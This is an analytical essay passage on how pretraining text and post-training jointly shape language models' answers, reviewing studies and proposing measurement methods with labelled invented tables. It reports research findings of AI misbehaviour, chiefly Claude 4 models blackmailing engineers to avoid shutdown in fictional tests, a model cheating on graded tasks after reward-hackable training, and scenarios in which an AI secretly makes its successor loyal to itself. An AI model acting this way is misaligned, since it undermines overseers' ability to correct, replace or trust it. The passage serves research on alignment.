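Post-training can also help a model use what it has stored. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes to check what information the models held internally. One task was to judge whether statements, including negated ones, were true. The probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

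In a second task, models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes again separated the two groups well, but the models' answers didn't, and post-training instead made those answers worse on average. In two models with public versions from each stage, the decline occurred during SFT. Both tasks concern information the model can work out from the prompt, so they don't directly test its memory for facts.

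Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a set of fine-tuning data. This made the model better at recognizing AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but less accurate on chat messages, where it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than messages an AI had produced.

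## What remains of pretraining frequency, and how can its share be measured?

Post-training can reverse a model's answer, but pretraining frequencies still affect the model. They help determine which answers reinforcement learning can find (coverage) and which implanted claims stay weak because they contradict too much else the model has learned. They also affect how well the model performs tasks with a single right answer and how it behaves in situations unlike its post-training examples.

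### Improbable answers are harder to produce

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a simple, fixed procedure can solve. In one, the model had to decode a message by moving each letter 13 places back in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, so a model that followed it exactly would decode a strange sentence as accurately as an ordinary one.

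The researchers took ordinary sentences from a news site, then made them less probable by swapping in words that fit the grammar but not the context. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They also shuffled the words to make a third, even less probable set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one.

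McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

Here $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and $P(\text{output})$ is how probable the answer is as text. Suppose the message fits the right sentence 20 times as well as a similar wrong one. If both are equally probable as text, the right one gets 95% of the probability. If the wrong one is 100 times as probable as text, the right one gets only 17%. A perfect decoder would give the wrong sentence a fit of zero, so its probability as text wouldn't matter.

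Task frequency mattered too. Both models decoded the 13-place cipher, which people use on forums to hide spoilers, much better than a 2-place cipher. The 2-place version is no more complex but about 60 times rarer in web text.

The sentence experiments didn't count how often anything appeared in a training corpus. A shuffled sentence probably appears nowhere in the pretraining text, so its low probability reflects what the model has learned about word order in general. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed the effect after post-training, but without results for their base models, we can't tell how much post-training weakened it.

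McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The model did much better overall, but its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

The effect of task frequency was harder to see in o1. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. In a sorting task, its accuracy was similar for alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when all the words began with the same letter, it did substantially better at alphabetical order. Near-perfect scores can therefore hide an effect of frequency. OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's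 training, so comparing it with GPT-4 doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning changed.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied further fine-tuning of post-trained models. The behaviour learned in post-training declined quickly at first, then more slowly once the model was close to its pretraining behaviour. This tendency, which they call elasticity, was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

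They attribute this to the difference in dataset size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, their theorem predicts that a little further training will worsen the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pretraining data.

The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are an average over all its training data, weighted by dataset size. If so, a small alignment set would hardly change the model, but the fine-tuning experiments show that it can change it more than that. The drift may still be real even if dataset size isn't the cause. Post-training may depend on smaller changes to the weights, which later training can disrupt more easily. A general drift also doesn't show that any particular claim returns to its old probability.

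### Changing how pretraining text describes AI

Changing the pretraining text is a more direct way to find out what survives post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One version had ordinary web text. For another, they replaced the documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the total, with other pages. The other two had the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems made good choices in one version's documents and bad choices in the other's.

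The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The machine-written documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents per scenario in each version. No documents were written for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

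| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe. Under a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI.

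In log-odds, the gap between these two models was 2.11 before post-training and 1.65 after it, so about 78% of the effect of the added documents survived. In percentage points, the gap shrank from 36 to 25, so 69% survived. Both percentages are rough, partly because the base models didn't receive the same system prompt.

By contrast, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but less misaligned than the ordinary model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to target with post-training if the model has already learned it well. When they added such documents only near the end of base-model training, some of the increase in misalignment did survive post-training.

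Timing also mattered for the documents about well-behaved AI. Adding 500 million tokens of them in a short final stage led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for about ten times as much text spread over all of training. A count over the entire corpus would not show this difference in timing.

The post-training safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Post-training on more relevant examples might have left less of the original effect.

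### Behaviour outside the training examples

A mismatch of this kind may also explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed engineers who planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the models in these tests acted on their own through software tools. It concludes that the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

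In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Fine-tuning a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Stories combined with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This evidence is indirect, because such documents could improve a model's behaviour whatever had caused the problem, and the researchers didn't vary the original pretraining text.

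Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios that closely resembled the tests reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens of chats in which the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Although these chats were much less like the tests, the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

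Such success may be unusual. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Unwanted behaviour can also be limited to certain contexts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks, but on ordinary ethical tests it was no worse than the regular version unless the prompt said it would be graded. The article contrasts this with a 2025 experiment in which training a model to write insecure code led it to give immoral advice on unrelated subjects. Because results vary this much, a claim's probability in one context is poor evidence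 of its probability in another.

### Counting a claim in the training text

To measure how much pretraining frequency contributes to a claim's probability, researchers need a model with public training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Olmo 3 has both. A suitable claim to test would be the misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

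Researchers can start by counting how often the claim appears in the training data. The search tool infini-gram counts exact strings in corpora of trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace takes an Olmo model's answer and finds passages in the training data that match parts of that answer word for word.

A researcher then has to read a sample of the matches, because articles that debunk the claim also contain its wording. Suppose a search finds 10,000 documents and, in a sample of 300, 45% assert the claim, 35% deny it and 20% do neither. That implies roughly 4,500 assertions and 3,500 denials, or log-odds of 0.25. With a sample that small, the true share of assertions could easily be anywhere from 39% to 51%. Researchers should also count each training stage separately, and count a repeated page once for each time the model was trained on it.

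This shows that the text contained the claim and roughly how often, but not that the model learned the claim from those documents. A verbatim match in OLMoTrace doesn't show that either, since a model can produce a common phrase without having learned it from the matching passage. A count of zero is weak evidence that the claim was absent, because the search may have missed other wordings.

### Measuring the claim at every stage

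The next step is to put the claim to each checkpoint in many different ways and average the log-odds:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\frac{P_s(A \mid x_i)}{P_s(B \mid x_i)}$$

Here $s$ is the checkpoint, $x_i$ is one of $N$ prompts, $A$ is the claim and $B$ is its denial.

Half of the prompts should reverse the question, so that any bias toward "yes" cancels out. Suppose "yes" has log-odds of 1.8 when the question is whether the Wall is visible from the Moon, and 0.6 when the question is whether it is invisible. The log-odds that the Wall is visible are then +1.8 and −0.6, which average to +0.6. The remaining 1.2 is the bias toward "yes".

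The table shows invented results for the claim.

| Checkpoint | Log-odds of the claim | Change |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | +0.6 | |
| After midtraining | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| After SFT | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| After DPO | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −2.5 | +0.1 |

These figures would show that most of the decline happened during SFT and DPO, and about a quarter during midtraining, before post-training began. They wouldn't show why, because the SFT examples might have denied this particular claim or taught the model to correct misconceptions in general.

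They also wouldn't show what frequency contributed, because the claim has only one frequency in this corpus. Comparing many claims with different frequencies gives some indication, but common claims differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, people who write post-training examples are more likely to have heard of a common misconception and included a correction.

### Changing the count and retraining

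Isolating the effect of frequency requires a retraining experiment like the one outlined for political leanings, except that the corpora differ in how many documents assert the claim and every model gets the same post-training. The log-odds in the next table are invented.

| Documents that assert the claim | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
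| 10,000 | +1.0 | −2.2 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of documents adds 1.0 to the log-odds before post-training and 0.4 after it, so 40% of the effect of frequency remains. But the final models assign the claim a probability of only 5% to 10%, so post-training determines which answer they usually give here, even though frequency still has a measurable effect.

The 40% would apply only to this claim and this post-training. Other post-training could reverse the effect, as happened when the documents about badly behaved AI led to a less misaligned model.

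Such experiments require a lot of computing. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, which was too much for them to repeat runs and see how much the results varied by chance. Training an existing base model on additional documents takes far less computing, but it may overstate the documents' effect, since documents added late in training changed the base models most in that study.

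Using an invented claim ensures that the original corpus doesn't already contain it in a wording the researchers missed. But an invented claim may not compete with an established one, so the result may not apply to popular misconceptions or well-known facts.

### Base models that have seen more than web text

Comparisons between training stages can understate the effect of assistant-style text if the base model was already trained on some. Olmo 3's base model was, and GLM 4's may have been. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice material in midtraining so that their base models would be familiar with the test format. Testing a checkpoint from before midtraining can avoid the problem, although its answers may be harder to interpret.

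A new base model can also learn claims that an older model acquired in post-training, if the older model wrote some of the pretraining documents. For example, several models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. A search tool would correctly count such documents as pretraining text, but their contents would partly reflect another developer's post-training. Researchers can count them separately if the corpus labels them, but ordinary web pages rarely have such labels.

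The wording and format of the prompt can also favour one of the models. A question in chat format is familiar to a post-trained model but may not be to a base model. Testing both models in both formats shows how much this matters. Suppose the log-odds for the Great Wall claim are as follows:

| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Post-trained model | −0.3 | −2.5 |

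The change from the base model in plain text to the post-trained model in chat format is −3.1, of which 0.5 comes from the format alone. With the format held constant, the change is −2.6 in chat and only −0.9 in plain text, and each result is valid for its own format.

The log-odds mean little if the claim and its denial together receive almost no probability, as with Mistral's base model in the country test.

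### Blaming alignment for a base model's answers

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, argues that alignment training causes models to suppress facts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The test used 31 true statements, each with false alternatives closer to the government's position. Qwen3-8B-Base gave the true statement a higher probability than every alternative in 14 of the 31 cases, including 8 of the 9 neutral statements but only 1 of the 5 most provocative.

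However, this model is labeled a base model. If the label is accurate, alignment training had not yet happened and can't have lowered these probabilities. The low scores could reflect the pretraining text, instruction-style or machine-written material within it, or the design of the test. Running the same test on the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B would show whether post-training made a difference. The main measurements don't support Sanchez's explanation, but it could still be right, since other research suggests that post-training introduced censorship in an earlier Qwen model.

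The design of the test probably explains some of the failures. The neutral statement about Tiananmen is that the government used military force against protesters in 1989, while the most provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre. These are different claims, and one may appear far more often than the other in the training text. The lower score for provocative statements therefore doesn't show that the model suppresses the same fact when the framing changes.

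The score also adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence without correcting for length. Two extra tokens with a probability of 10% each would lower it by 4.6, more than the average shortfall of 4.42 for the "pointed" statements, the grade just above neutral. When a true statement is compared with three false ones, as in the Tiananmen examples, chance alone would give a pass rate of 25%, close to the 22% for pointed statements and 20% for provocative ones.

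Sanchez also trained adapters, which are small added modules, to make the true statements more probable. The adapters succeeded on all 15 training statements. On the other 16, the 8-billion-parameter model passed an average of 11.2% with one kind of adapter and 22.5% with another, which the paper compares with 6.5% without an adapter. But the model originally passed 14 of the 31 statements, so random selections from them should pass about 45% on average. The two baselines are hard to reconcile, and if the higher one is right, the adapters made the results worse.

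Even a clear improvement could mean that the adapters had learned to favour any sentence critical of the Chinese government. Adding false criticisms to the test would help distinguish this from the recovery of suppressed facts.
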